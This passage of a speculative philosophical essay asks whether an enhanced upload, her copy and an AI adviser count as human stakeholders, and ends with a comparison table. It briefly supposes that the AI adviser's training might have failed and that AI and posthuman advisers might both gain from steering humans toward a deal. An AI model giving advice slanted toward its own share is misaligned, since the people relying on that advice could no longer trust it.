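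They could still hire posthumans as advisers, preferably several who competed with one another and whom they could dismiss. Quill might be a better adviser than Olga, since an AI that held human values and wanted nothing for itself would have no share to protect, but it would be hard to know whether its training had worked. Quill and Olga could check each other's advice, although this would help less if posthumans and AI systems would both gain from the 60% offer.

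Olga has good reasons to join Rosa in insisting on equal basic protection, and she may still love people who never enhanced themselves, so none of this makes her an enemy. She can have a secure place in the agreement without being on Rosa's side of it. In the table, Olga and Petra are assumed to be conscious, and "human stakeholder" means someone who counts because they are human.

| | Olga, the enhanced upload | Petra, her copy | Quill, the AI |
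|---|---|---|---|
| Is human | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Holds a human's earlier claims | Yes, if she survived the scan | A share of Olga's at most | No |
| Descends from humanity | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Moravec's sense |
| Shares human values | Only if hers have lasted | Only if Olga's have lasted | Yes, if its training worked |
| Has moral status of its own | Yes | Yes, in full | Unknown |
| Still a stakeholder? | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
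| Still a human stakeholder? | Disputed | Disputed | No |
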